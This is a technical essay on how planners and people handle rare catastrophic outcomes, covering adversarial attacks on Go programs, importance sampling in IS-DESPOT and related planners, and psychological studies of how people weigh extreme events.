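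Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against attackers trained to beat it:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More training on hand-built examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different kind of network (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

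None of the defences had stopped new attackers by January 2025, when the paper was last revised, though they did make attacks harder. Against the program that had been through nine rounds, another new attacker won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but a slightly different ring of stones, which a human would handle just as easily, would beat the program again.

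### Would a value of computation find the winning reply?

UCT leaves out most of what VOC measures, so its failures in chess don't show that an agent using VOC would fail too. With moves A and B, suppose the agent thinks each of the 30 replies to A has a 0.2% chance of winning for the opponent. If it assumes that the opponent will find any such reply, A is worth about 0.41, still more than B's 0.3. Checking one reply has a 0.2% chance of revealing the loss and saving the agent 1.3, so the check is worth 0.0026. Checking all 30 is worth about 0.076, so the agent has good reason to look if the checks take little computation.

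The result changes if the agent assumes that its opponent moves at random. Finding one winning reply then lowers A's estimated value only from 0.5 to about 0.45, which is still higher than B's, so no single check has any value. Even an exact VOC calculation can therefore ignore the refutation because its model of the opponent is wrong. A one-step rule also has the problem described earlier, because it assigns no value to the first step towards a refutation several moves deep.

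KataGo's mistake would be worse under VOC. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, an agent that puts its chance of winning at 99% can't expect to gain more than 0.01 from further search, however long. If the penalty for each rollout is appreciable, the agent will soon stop and play the losing move. KataGo kept searching regardless of its confidence, and that search saved it in some of the games.

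## Importance sampling inside a planner

Importance sampling lets a planner simulate chance disasters more often, even though no opponent seeks them out. The planner draws some outcomes more often than they would really occur, then gives each of them less weight in the average.

### Weights that keep the average correct

Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for outcome $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the payoff. The planner needs the average payoff under $p$, but it draws outcomes from a proposal distribution $q$ that makes the dangerous ones more common. To correct for this, it multiplies each payoff by the weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$:

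$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] = \sum_x p(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \mathbb{E}_q[w f]$$

If an outcome is sampled fifty times as often as it would be under the true distribution, each sample of it gets one-fiftieth of the weight. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as $q$ gives some probability to every outcome that contributes to the true average.

When the hazard is present, action A yields 10 with probability 0.99 and −10,000 with probability 0.01. If the planner draws the loss half the time, the loss has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and counts as −200. The ordinary result has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and counts as 19.8. The average of −200 and 19.8 is −90.1, which is A's true value.

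The table compares this proposal with three others. The last column gives the number of rollouts needed to reduce the standard error of the estimate to 9, about a tenth of A's true value.

| Chance of drawing the loss | Loss counts as | Ordinary result counts as | Standard deviation per rollout | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (forward sampling) | −10,000 | 10 | 996 | 12,200 |
| 50% | −200 | 19.8 | 110 | 150 |
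| 91% (best proposal) | −109.9 | 109.9 | 63 | 49 |
| 0.1% | −100,000 | 9.9 | 3,161 | 123,000 |

The best proposal is the one with the lowest variance. If $\mu$ is the true average, the variance of one weighted payoff is

$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)^2}{q(x)} - \mu^2$$

Only the sum depends on $q$, and it is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\,|f(x)|$. For the loss this product is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, and for the ordinary result it is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the best proposal draws the loss 100/109.9 ≈ 91% of the time.

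A bad proposal can be worse than forward sampling. If the designer misjudges the danger and chooses a proposal that samples the loss a tenth as often, the planner needs ten times as many rollouts. *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (Aolaritei, Van Parys and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common description of the method as a "double-edged sword". The best proposal is also unavailable in practice, because it usually depends on the quantity the planner is trying to estimate (*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions*, 2026). The planner can instead estimate the proposal roughly in a first round of sampling and use that estimate in a second.

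Importance sampling can also raise the value of computation. For an agent that gives the hazard a probability of 0.05, a forward rollout was worth too little to justify a penalty of 0.1. If the agent can sample so that a hazard, when present, produces the loss in half of the rollouts, a rollout is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 90.1, or about 2.25. The agent then simulates until it sees the loss or five rollouts in a row yield 10. If the hazard is present, the agent misses it about 3% of the time.

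To use importance sampling, someone must know which outcomes to make more likely. In this small example, a planner with a list of A's two outcomes could calculate the average without sampling. Importance sampling is useful when there are too many possible futures to list but the designer has some idea of what makes a future dangerous.

### How IS-DESPOT plans

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, built the method into a planner for POMDPs, which they call IS-DESPOT. In the first version of the paper, from 2016, Luo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of importance sampling for robot planning under uncertainty. IS-DESPOT extends a planner that Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016) describe in *DESPOT*. It works as follows:

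1. The planner draws a fixed number of scenarios. A scenario consists of a possible starting state and a list of random numbers that settle every later chance event, so a given sequence of actions has only one result in it.
2. It builds a tree that contains every action but only those observations that occur in the scenarios. With 3 actions, 18 possible observations and five steps, a full tree has about 459 million end points. A tree built from 500 scenarios has at most 121,500.
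3. It searches the tree for the plan with the best weighted average reward, minus a penalty for the plan's size.
4. The agent takes the plan's first action, observes what happens, updates its beliefs and starts again.

Plain DESPOT draws scenarios at their natural probabilities. IS-DESPOT draws them from a proposal and weights the rewards. For $K$ scenarios, it looks for the plan $\pi$ that maximises

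$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} w_{k,t}\,\gamma^t r_{k,t} \;-\; \lambda|\pi|$$

Here $r_{k,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ of scenario $k$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The weight $w_{k,t}$ is the product of the ratios $p/q$ for the chance events up to that step. The plan has $|\pi|$ decision points, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. This penalty, called regularisation, helps prevent overfitting. With only a few hundred scenarios, a complicated plan can score well because it happens to suit them, then do badly in others.

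The total reward $v$ that follows from a state $s$ is itself uncertain, so Luo and colleagues had to extend the usual formula for the best proposal. For estimating the value of a single plan, they prove that it is

$$q(s) \propto p(s)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[v \mid s]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v \mid s)}$$

A state therefore gets extra samples if its average reward is far from zero or if its reward varies a lot. A dangerous state can look harmless on average because the agent usually escapes, but the occasional failure raises the variance.

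Luo and colleagues learned the two quantities by running 50,000 simulations of each task in advance, using plain DESPOT. They grouped the states by a few hand-chosen features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and recorded the mean and variance of the reward in each group.

### A tiger behind the safer door

One of their tests, AsymmetricTiger, starts with the same gamble as the hazard example. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with a probability of only 0.01 that it is behind the right one. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10 if the tiger is on the left and −10,000 if it is on the right, so opening it immediately has an expected reward of −90.1. Opening the left door when the tiger is there gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time.

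Opening the right door is worth about −7.8 if the agent has heard the tiger on the left once, and about 6.9 if it has heard it there twice. The agent should therefore keep listening after the first report, even though the tiger is almost certainly on the left.

In the practice runs, the average reward when the tiger was on the right was only about −66, but the variance was about 567,000. A proposal based on the average alone would draw that state 13% of the time. IS-DESPOT also took the variance into account and drew it 60% of the time.

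Luo and colleagues compared IS-DESPOT with plain DESPOT and with POMCP, a version of UCT for POMDPs, on five tasks, giving each planner one second per step. The table shows average total reward. The normalised version of IS-DESPOT divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of scenarios, which introduces a small bias but often makes the estimates steadier.

| Task | POMCP | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalised |
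|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsymmetricTiger | −5.60 | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| CollisionAvoidance | −4.19 | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Demining | −17.11 | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| RockSample | 15.32 | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman | 294.16 | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

With 32 scenarios, IS-DESPOT was already close to the best possible result on AsymmetricTiger, while plain DESPOT did not match it even with 500. Before any report, 500 forward samples almost always include a tiger on the right. After one report that the tiger is on the left, the probability that it is on the right falls to about 0.18%, and 500 forward samples then have a 41% chance of missing that case. When they miss it, DESPOT treats opening the right door as safe one report too soon.

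In CollisionAvoidance, an aircraft crosses a grid towards an obstacle that moves at random, and a collision carries a penalty of 1,000. Only the normalised version was clearly better than DESPOT; the other version's small advantage was within the margin of error. In Demining, a robot searches a field of 100 squares, each with a 5% chance of holding a mine, and the penalty for stepping on one is 1,000. Luo and colleagues confirmed that the gain in this task came from fewer explosions.

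Importance sampling made no clear difference on RockSample, a standard test in which a robot collects valuable rocks and no rare states have serious consequences. This fits the explanation that the method helps by sampling rare dangers. However, the comparison does not count the 50,000 practice runs, and the disasters were only moderately rare.

### A vehicle among pedestrians

Luo and colleagues also tried IS-DESPOT on a small self-driving vehicle on a university plaza. They could not collect enough driving data to learn a proposal, so they studied near-collisions under plain DESPOT and built one by hand. The proposal covered the three main causes: pedestrians who suddenly changed direction, several consecutive failures to slow down, and distracted pedestrians who walked straight into the vehicle's path.

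They then set up a scene in which a pedestrian walked towards a shop and abruptly turned towards a garage. Plain DESPOT had drawn almost no scenarios with the garage as the destination, so the vehicle sped up and later had to make an emergency stop. With IS-DESPOT, the vehicle held its speed and slowed down in time.

In 15,000 simulated drives with each planner, IS-DESPOT collided about a quarter as often as DESPOT, with similar travel times. Both planners collided in fewer than one drive in a thousand, so the comparison depends on a small number of collisions. Raising the penalty for a collision hardly reduced the collision rate, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence that DESPOT failed to sample some of the critical events. A larger penalty can't affect a planner's decision if no collision occurs in the scenarios it samples.

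### Weights that multiply at every step

The weight of a scenario is a product of ratios, one for each step, so it can become very large in a long plan. Luo and colleagues prove a bound that holds with high probability for every plan the search could produce. The plan's true value is at least a fixed fraction of its estimate, minus an error term. That term shrinks as the number of scenarios grows, but it is proportional to the reward range and to the largest possible weight over $D$ steps:

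$$W_{\max} = \left(\max \frac{p}{q}\right)^{D}$$

Their proof treats importance sampling as plain DESPOT on a different problem, in which chance events follow $q$ and the rewards include the weights. Every plan has the same value in both problems, so DESPOT's guarantee carries over. But the largest ratio is never below 1, so the bound for IS-DESPOT is never tighter than the one for DESPOT. The evidence that importance sampling improves planning therefore comes from the experiments.

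Suppose a plan exposes the agent to the hazard's 1% risk at each of ten steps, and the proposal raises each risk to 50%. The largest weight for a single step is 1.98, for the ordinary result, so the largest weight over ten steps is 1.98 to the tenth power, or about 926. Keeping the same error bound would take roughly 926 times as many scenarios. With the 91% proposal, which was best for a single step, the largest weight over ten steps would be about 26 billion.

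The problem extends beyond worst-case bounds. Under the model, the agent has about a 90% chance of getting through all ten steps without a loss, but only one scenario in 1,024 drawn from the 50% proposal is loss-free. A planner that draws 500 scenarios has a 61% chance of drawing no loss-free scenario, and would then neglect the most likely course of events instead of the disaster.

A proposal that raises the risk less avoids this. At a risk of about 6.7% per step, half of the scenarios contain at least one loss, and the largest weight is only 1.81. In AsymmetricTiger, only the tiger's location and what the agent hears are uncertain, so the proposal needs to change the odds only when the tiger's location is drawn.

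*When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (2025), which concerns rare delays in queues, describes another remedy. The planner weights each state by how often it would occur under the model relative to the proposal, instead of multiplying ratios along a whole path. This can reduce the variance substantially.

A designer can also cap the weights, as Kim (2016) did in *Optimal planning with rare catastrophic events* when estimating the risk of aircraft collisions. Caps make estimates steadier but biased. In the ten-step example, a cap of 10 would cut the ordinary future's share of the estimate from 90% to about 1%, making the plan look far more dangerous than it is.

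### Disasters missing from the practice runs

IS-DESPOT learned its proposals from ordinary simulations, which can miss the same disasters as an ordinary planner. An event with a probability of 1 in 50,000 per simulation has a 37% chance of never occurring in 50,000 simulations, and a one-in-a-million event has a 95% chance. If the event never occurs, the simulations provide no data from which to learn a proposal that samples it more often.

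It may even remove the event, because the formula gives a group of states no samples if every practice run through it returned exactly zero. This happened harmlessly in CollisionAvoidance for some positions from which the aircraft could not hit the obstacle. But if a collision from those positions had been very unlikely instead of impossible, the planner would never have simulated one, however many scenarios it drew. A designer could prevent this by giving every state some minimum share of the samples.

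Luo and colleagues suggest learning the proposal in rounds, using simulations from each round to build the next proposal. This could reach progressively rarer events if the early rounds contain some sign of where the danger lies. Researchers use such adaptive proposals mainly to test finished systems.

Someone building a proposal by hand must foresee the danger, and even then the proposal may not help. In Pocman, a maze game in which ghosts hunt the agent, Luo and colleagues knew that being caught was the rare and harmful event. Their hand-built proposal raised the probability that a ghost gives chase by the same amount at every distance. Its average reward was 317.02, no better than plain DESPOT's 317.90. The learned proposal raised the probability by an amount that varied with distance, and its average reward was 326.92.

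Importance sampling also can't correct the model. If the model gives a disaster zero probability, samples containing it get zero weight even when the proposal forces it to occur. If the model puts the hazard's risk at 0.1% when the true risk is 1%, more sampling makes the estimate converge to the wrong value.

### Estimating a value or choosing an action

A planner estimates values in order to choose an action, and the best proposal for estimating one action's value can be a poor one for making the choice. Suppose the agent faces both an earthquake that is equally harmful under A and B, as in the earlier example, and a fault that would affect only A:

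| Event | Probability | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Samples under the best proposal for estimating A | Samples under the best proposal for comparing A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.98 | 10 | 0 | 8% | 33% |
| Earthquake | 0.01 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 77% | 0% |
| Fault in A | 0.01 | −2,000 | 0 | 15% | 67% |

B is better by 10.2 on average. The earthquake dominates the value of both actions, but sampling it doesn't help the planner choose between them. If the planner evaluates both actions on the same sampled events, as DESPOT does, the standard deviation per sample of the estimated difference is 200 with forward sampling, 61 with the proposal for estimating A, and 28 with the proposal for comparing the actions. To compare A and B equally well, the planner would need nearly five times as many samples with the estimation proposal as with the comparison proposal.

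Abbasnejad, Domke and Sanner (2015), in *Loss-Calibrated Monte Carlo Action Selection*, derived a proposal for choosing. With two actions, the expected regret is the difference in their values multiplied by the probability of picking the worse one. They found an upper limit on that probability in which only the variance of the estimated difference depends on the proposal, and then minimised this variance. For any number of actions with utilities $u(x,a)$, the result is

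$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{\sum_{a}\sum_{a' \neq a}\big(u(x,a) - u(x,a')\big)^2}$$

*Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (2022) contrasts this aim with that of another importance-sampling method, which estimates expected utility.

Unlike VOC, the formula counts differences between all pairs of actions, including ones the agent would never choose. Suppose the designer adds an action C that loses 10,000 in half the cases where nothing unusual happens, and otherwise has the same payoffs as B. C is plainly a bad choice, but nearly all the samples would go to its large, frequent losses. The fault in A would get about 0.4% of them, less than the 1% it gets from forward sampling. The planner would have to drop C from the comparison before using the formula.

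In tests on a simulated power plant and a robot, Abbasnejad and colleagues found the best action with a fraction of the samples that forward sampling needed. The robot test provides little evidence about disasters, even though the robot could fall down stairs. Falling had a utility of 1, an uneventful move 10, and reaching the charger 400, so most of the difference between actions came from the large reward at the charger, and the samples clustered there.

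IS-DESPOT's proposal distribution is designed to estimate the value of a single plan. Luo and colleagues prove that it also works for other plans whose rewards have a similar mean and variance from every state, and they argue that the search quickly narrows to such plans. But the most important decision may still be between very different plans. For example, when the tiger is on the right, opening the right door gives a reward of −10,000 and opening the left door gives a reward of 10.

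A planner could combine the two approaches by replacing the total reward in Luo and colleagues' formula with the difference in total reward between the two leading actions. If $d$ is that difference, the proposal becomes

$$q(s) \propto p(s)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[d \mid s]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d \mid s)}$$

This would ignore the earthquake and still allow for uncertain rewards. But the planner would have to identify the leading actions first, and it may need good samples to do that.

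Aolaritei and colleagues study this circularity. Their algorithm updates the decision and the proposal together after each sample, and concentrates sampling on outcomes where a small change in the decision matters most. As the number of samples grows, it becomes as accurate as a method that used the best available proposal from the start. The proof assumes that the decision can vary continuously and that the expected loss is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one. It therefore doesn't apply to a choice between two doors. The algorithm must also be able to calculate the ratio $p/q$.

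*Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses reweighted scenarios to choose between trajectories for a self-driving car. The planner searches more than 10,000 possible futures within milliseconds. It then resamples the scenarios to favour those where other road users have hazardous intentions, reweights them, and checks candidate trajectories across scenarios. The planner's speed also helps, because 10,000 forward samples would miss a 1 in 2,000 event less than 1% of the time, although they would miss a one-in-a-million event 99% of the time.

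However, the tree search in Vec-QMDP assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the first action. From then on, the car plans in each simulated future as if it knew where every pedestrian would go. An earlier method also planned for each scenario separately, and Ye and colleagues criticised it for optimising an upper bound on the true value. This kind of search can undervalue early caution, though checking each trajectory against other scenarios should correct some of the error.

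*Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reweights the agent's actions instead of chance events. When ordinary MCTS tries an action that sends the agent over a cliff, the bad result lowers the estimates back to the root, even if the agent could easily avoid that action. The new method tries a wider variety of actions, then gives less weight to paths whose actions turned out badly. This is reasonable when the agent can avoid the fall by choosing differently, but a loss that follows A by chance has to keep its full weight, because no later choice can prevent it once the agent has taken A.

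## Rare outcomes in human planning and choice

People also have to decide with only a few possible futures in mind, often dramatic ones. Someone booking a flight may picture a crash, although almost every flight lands safely. People overestimate the probability of events that come to mind easily, a tendency psychologists call the availability bias. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that this bias may be a good use of limited time. If they are right, an agent that rations its thinking well will give rare disasters more attention than their probability warrants.

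### Thinking of outcomes by their importance

One of their examples is riding a motorcycle without a helmet. They suppose that this carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster worth −1,000,000,000, and that every other outcome is worth between −1 and 1. The expected value of riding without a helmet is then about −1,000, so the rider should wear one. But a rider who imagined outcomes at their true probabilities would have to imagine almost 700,000 of them to have an even chance of including the disaster.

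Lieder and colleagues suggest that people do something like importance sampling instead. Under their rule, utility-weighted sampling, outcome $o$ comes to mind with probability

$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o) - \bar{u}|$$

Here $p(o)$ is the outcome's probability, $u(o)$ is how much better or worse it is than not taking the action, and $\bar{u}$ is the average result of similar past decisions. The person then averages the imagined results, giving each a weight of $1/|u(o) - \bar{u}|$ to correct for thinking of extreme outcomes too often.

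If $\bar{u}$ is 0, the person takes the action whenever good outcomes have come to mind more often than bad ones, because the weighted average is then positive. If the ordinary outcomes of the motorcycle ride are worth 1, the disaster makes up about 99.9% of what comes to mind, so imagining a single outcome is usually enough for the person to decide against the ride.

In the hazard example, when the hazard is present, the loss of 10,000 makes up 91% of the outcomes that come to mind. An agent that imagined three outcomes and went with the majority would reject A 98% of the time. With three forward samples, it would have only a 3% chance of seeing the loss.

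The estimates can be badly biased. A rider who imagines only the disaster puts the value of the ride at −1,000,000,000, a million times worse than it is. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because variance soon makes up most of the expected squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. As the number of imagined outcomes $s$ grows, the squared bias shrinks in proportion to $1/s^2$, but the variance shrinks only in proportion to $1/s$. The variance would be lowest if $\bar{u}$ were the action's true expected utility, so they use the average of past results in its place.

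The bias can also make an agent too cautious. If A's chance of the loss is only 1 in 2,000, A is the better choice, worth 4.995, but the loss still makes up a third of the outcomes that come to mind. An agent that imagined only one outcome would therefore wrongly reject A a third of the time. With forward sampling, it would almost never do so. This mistake lowers the average payoff by about 1.7 per choice. When the hazard is present, utility-weighted sampling raises the same agent's average payoff by about 81 per choice compared with forward sampling.

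### Evidence from frequency judgments and gambles

The rule predicts that people will overestimate an event's frequency more if the event is more extreme. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 39 events in 2015, paying a bonus for accuracy, and to rate how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. Across the 37 events that were not attention checks, the rank correlation between extremity and overestimation was 0.46. On average, people's estimates were about 160 times too high for murder and about ten times too high for suicide. Their estimates were nearly right for headaches and about half the true figure for moving home.

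However, the extreme events on the list were also mostly rare, and people tend to overestimate small frequencies in general. Lieder and colleagues therefore turned to a 2014 experiment by Madan, Ludvig and Spetch, in which one option gave either 40 points or nothing and another took away either 40 points or nothing, in both cases with equal probability. People tended to think of the extreme results first and to overestimate how often they had occurred. Rarity can't explain this, since the extreme results were as likely as the alternative, but losing 40 points half the time is very different from a rare disaster.

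Lieder and colleagues also tested the rule on gambles with stated odds, using data from a prediction contest. On 60 new problems, the rule was right 87% of the time about whether people would favour the riskier option, compared with 93% for cumulative prospect theory, a leading psychological model of risky choice. The rule was more accurate than prospect theory about how often people chose each option, with a mean squared error of 0.027 against 0.084. The best models from the contest had errors of about 0.012.

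In one well-known puzzle, most people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Under utility-weighted sampling, the 1% chance of nothing makes up 42% of the imagined outcomes. If the experimenter removes the 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, most people switch to the gamble. The model's preference also switches, but much more weakly than people's. It chooses the certain $2,400 about 56% of the time in the first case and the gamble only 50.4% of the time in the second.

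### Less exaggeration when time is short

The argument from variance works best when a person imagines many outcomes, but the theory is about people who imagine only a few. Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018), in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, derived a rule that takes the bias into account as well. If $d$ is the difference between an outcome's utility and the expected utility, the rule is

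$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|d|\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{|d|\sqrt{s}}}$$

The square root is close to 1 for extreme outcomes and larger for ordinary ones, so a person with little time should exaggerate extremes less. Suppose two equally likely outcomes differ from the average by 1 and by 100. Under Lieder and colleagues' rule, the extreme outcome comes to mind 100 times as often as the other. Under the new rule, the ratio is 71 if the person can imagine only one outcome and 95 if they can imagine 100. The two rules converge as $s$ grows.

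The adjustment hardly matters for a severe disaster. In the motorcycle example, it lowers the probability that a single imagined outcome is the disaster from 99.90% to 99.86%.

With only two imagined outcomes, the new rule reproduced a common pattern in which people gamble when gains are unlikely or losses are likely, and play safe when gains are likely or losses are unlikely. Lieder and colleagues' rule needed random noise in the utilities to do the same. Nobandegani and colleagues also predicted that people choosing between a gamble and its average value would choose similarly whether they imagined one outcome or thought for a very long time, but had not yet tested this.

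Multiplying every utility by the same number changes the formula's results, though, which is a flaw because it should not change a rational choice. If the two outcomes in the example differ from the average by 0.01 and 1 instead of 1 and 100, the extreme one comes to mind only 14 times as often as the other. The rule therefore doesn't determine exactly how much to exaggerate extreme outcomes until someone justifies a particular unit of utility.

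### People who learn the odds by sampling

Both rules assume the person already knows which outcomes are possible. A parent can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has seizures after a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, while a doctor may have vaccinated many children without seeing a case. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) uses this example to contrast decisions from description, in which people read the odds, with decisions from experience, in which they learn by trying.

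One hundred students each received three problems from a set of six. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see sample results, then chose one to play for real money. The table shows how many students chose the option with the rare outcome.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
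|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less, although the difference in the second row could be due to chance. In the third row, which is the most relevant to disasters, sampling doubled the share of students who risked losing 32, even though that option is slightly worse on average.

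The students drew a median of only 15 samples per problem, or about seven per option, and 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. In the problem with the loss of 32, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the risk, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined 80 data sets with more than 70,000 choices. The average difference between decisions from description and decisions from experience was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, but much smaller, or almost absent on one measure, when both were risky. In 36% of the trials in which people decided how long to sample, they missed at least one possible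 outcome. They sampled slightly more when losses were possible.

One objection is that these results may show only that small samples mislead people. Someone who has never seen a loss isn't underweighting it, because as far as they know it doesn't exist. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute this objection to Fox and Hadar but argue that the effect goes beyond sampling error. Wulff and colleagues also conclude that sampling error is not the only cause, though it is the largest. In studies that reduced or removed sampling error, the average difference was still 14.8 points, although the results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1. A difference also remained in trials where the frequencies people saw were close to the true odds.

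One possible reason people neglect rare outcomes is that they give recent results more weight, and a rare outcome is seldom recent. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, the second half of each student's samples predicted 75% of choices, and the first half only 59%. But only ten of the 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues examined found such an effect.

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. In Hertwig and colleagues' study, a loss of 32 points was worth 64 cents, and any probability up to 20% counted as rare. In the later data, the difference grew as the rare outcome became rarer, but only when the alternative was safe.

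### Stopping at a large loss

People can also see a loss clearly but neglect what comes after it. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) asked 46 volunteers to plan sequences of two to eight moves between six boxes on a screen, earning as much as possible. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and every move had a fixed gain or loss.

The largest gain was 140. The largest loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. In the group with losses of 140, there was always an equally good route that avoided the large loss. In the other two groups, the best route sometimes included the large loss.

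Volunteers could accept an immediate loss of 70 to reach a larger reward when they had only a few moves to plan. They tended to avoid the same loss when it came later in a longer sequence, and so missed the reward that followed it.

Huys and colleagues explained this with a model in which a person imagining a route may stop at any step, with a separate probability of stopping just after a large loss. They call stopping after a large loss "pruning". Suppose a route has a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140, and the person stops at the loss half the time. The route is worth 70, but the person's estimates of its value average −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0.

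The best version of the model also allowed for people's attraction to boxes that had often led to rewards. It predicted 91% of choices, compared with 77% for a model that searched every route to the end. In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of stopping the search was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. People also gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but this did not explain their tendency to stop after large losses.

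Pruning is sensible if it saves effort without changing the choice. An agent planning by value of computation would stop at a loss only when looking past it was unlikely to be worth the effort. But Huys and colleagues found no sign that volunteers pruned less in the groups where pruning cost them money, and concluded that it was a reflex. The evidence is limited because each group had only 15 or 16 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

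### How the findings fit together

Lieder and colleagues' account of memory helps explain why people can both exaggerate and neglect rare losses. They propose that each experience leaves a memory whose strength depends on how much the result differed from what the person expected. Stronger memories come to mind more often, so the person can recall extreme outcomes without having to search for them.

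Suppose the hazard is present, and people have tried A 100 times and expected a result of about 0. For someone who experienced the loss once, it makes up about 91% of the outcomes that come to mind, although it was only one of their 100 results. About 37% of people would never have experienced the loss, so they would not recall it, though they could still think of it if they had read about it.

On the contest's 60 test problems, Lieder and colleagues' models correctly predicted the direction of the difference between described and experienced gambles 95% of the time.

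When people prune after thinking of a loss, they still count that loss but may ignore what follows it. In Huys and colleagues' task, this usually meant missing a reward, but the same habit could also lead someone to overlook a disaster. If one route has a loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140, and another has a loss of 70 followed by a loss of 10,000, a person who stops at the first loss will see no difference between them.

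### Is the exaggeration rational?

One objection to utility-weighted sampling is that a person who already knew every outcome's probability and utility could calculate the expected utility directly. The account of memory resolves this objection for outcomes the person has experienced, but it is less helpful for new dangers that the person has to work out by reasoning.

Hotaling, Jarvstad and colleagues, in *How to Change the Weight of Rare Events in Decisions from Experience*, report a result that account does not easily explain. In four experiments with 489 participants, some people saw what each outcome was worth while they sampled, and others learned the values only afterwards. If extreme values strengthen memories as they form, those who saw the values while sampling should have given rare, extreme outcomes more weight. Instead, the estimates suggested that only those who learned the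 values afterwards overweighted rare events. A defender of the account could reply that learning the values later made the task more like a described gamble, where people imagine extreme outcomes without relying on memory.

Lieder and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't prove people use their time rationally. The number of imagined outcomes that best fitted the data ranged from one to ten across experiments and versions of the model. Nobody had independently measured how long it takes to imagine an outcome. If it takes very little time, a rational person would imagine many more and show less bias. The theory also lacks a rule for when to stop imagining outcomes, and Lieder and colleagues suggest that work such as Hay and colleagues' could supply one.

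The version of the model that fits people's choices may also protect them less than the ideal rule would. To fit choices between described gambles, Lieder and colleagues added random noise to each utility, with a standard deviation of 0.17 on a scale where the best and worst outcomes are 1 apart. A gain of 10 in the hazard example is only 0.001 on that scale, so the noise makes ordinary results seem much more important than they are. The loss would then make up about 14% of imagined outcomes instead of 91%. That is still 14 times its true probability, but an agent that imagined three outcomes would miss the loss more often than not.

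Mason, Ludvig and colleagues point out in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* that earlier experiments on decisions from experience had studied rarity and extremity separately, although many real decisions involve both. The rare outcomes in those experiments were mostly mild, and the extreme ones often had about a 50% chance of occurring. Even an experiment that combines the two can't expose volunteers to a ruinous loss, so it can't directly show how people treat one.

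## Making disasters frequent in training and testing

A simulated agent, unlike a human volunteer, can suffer a ruinous loss thousands of times without harm. Designers can therefore look for disasters in advance, with far more computing time than the agent has when making a decision. They can train the agent in a simulator where disasters are frequent, or test a finished agent by searching for ways to make it fail.

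### Training at a raised rate

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how much future reward to expect from each state. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state it just left towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the new state. If a disaster follows only one step in 10,000, almost no updates include it, and the few that do change the estimate sharply.

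Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, assume a simulator in which a rare event has a known probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The designer can change that probability but nothing else. If the simulator uses a raised rate $\hat\varepsilon$, the agent corrects each update with an importance-sampling weight $w$:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[w\,(r + \gamma V(s')) - V(s)\big]$$

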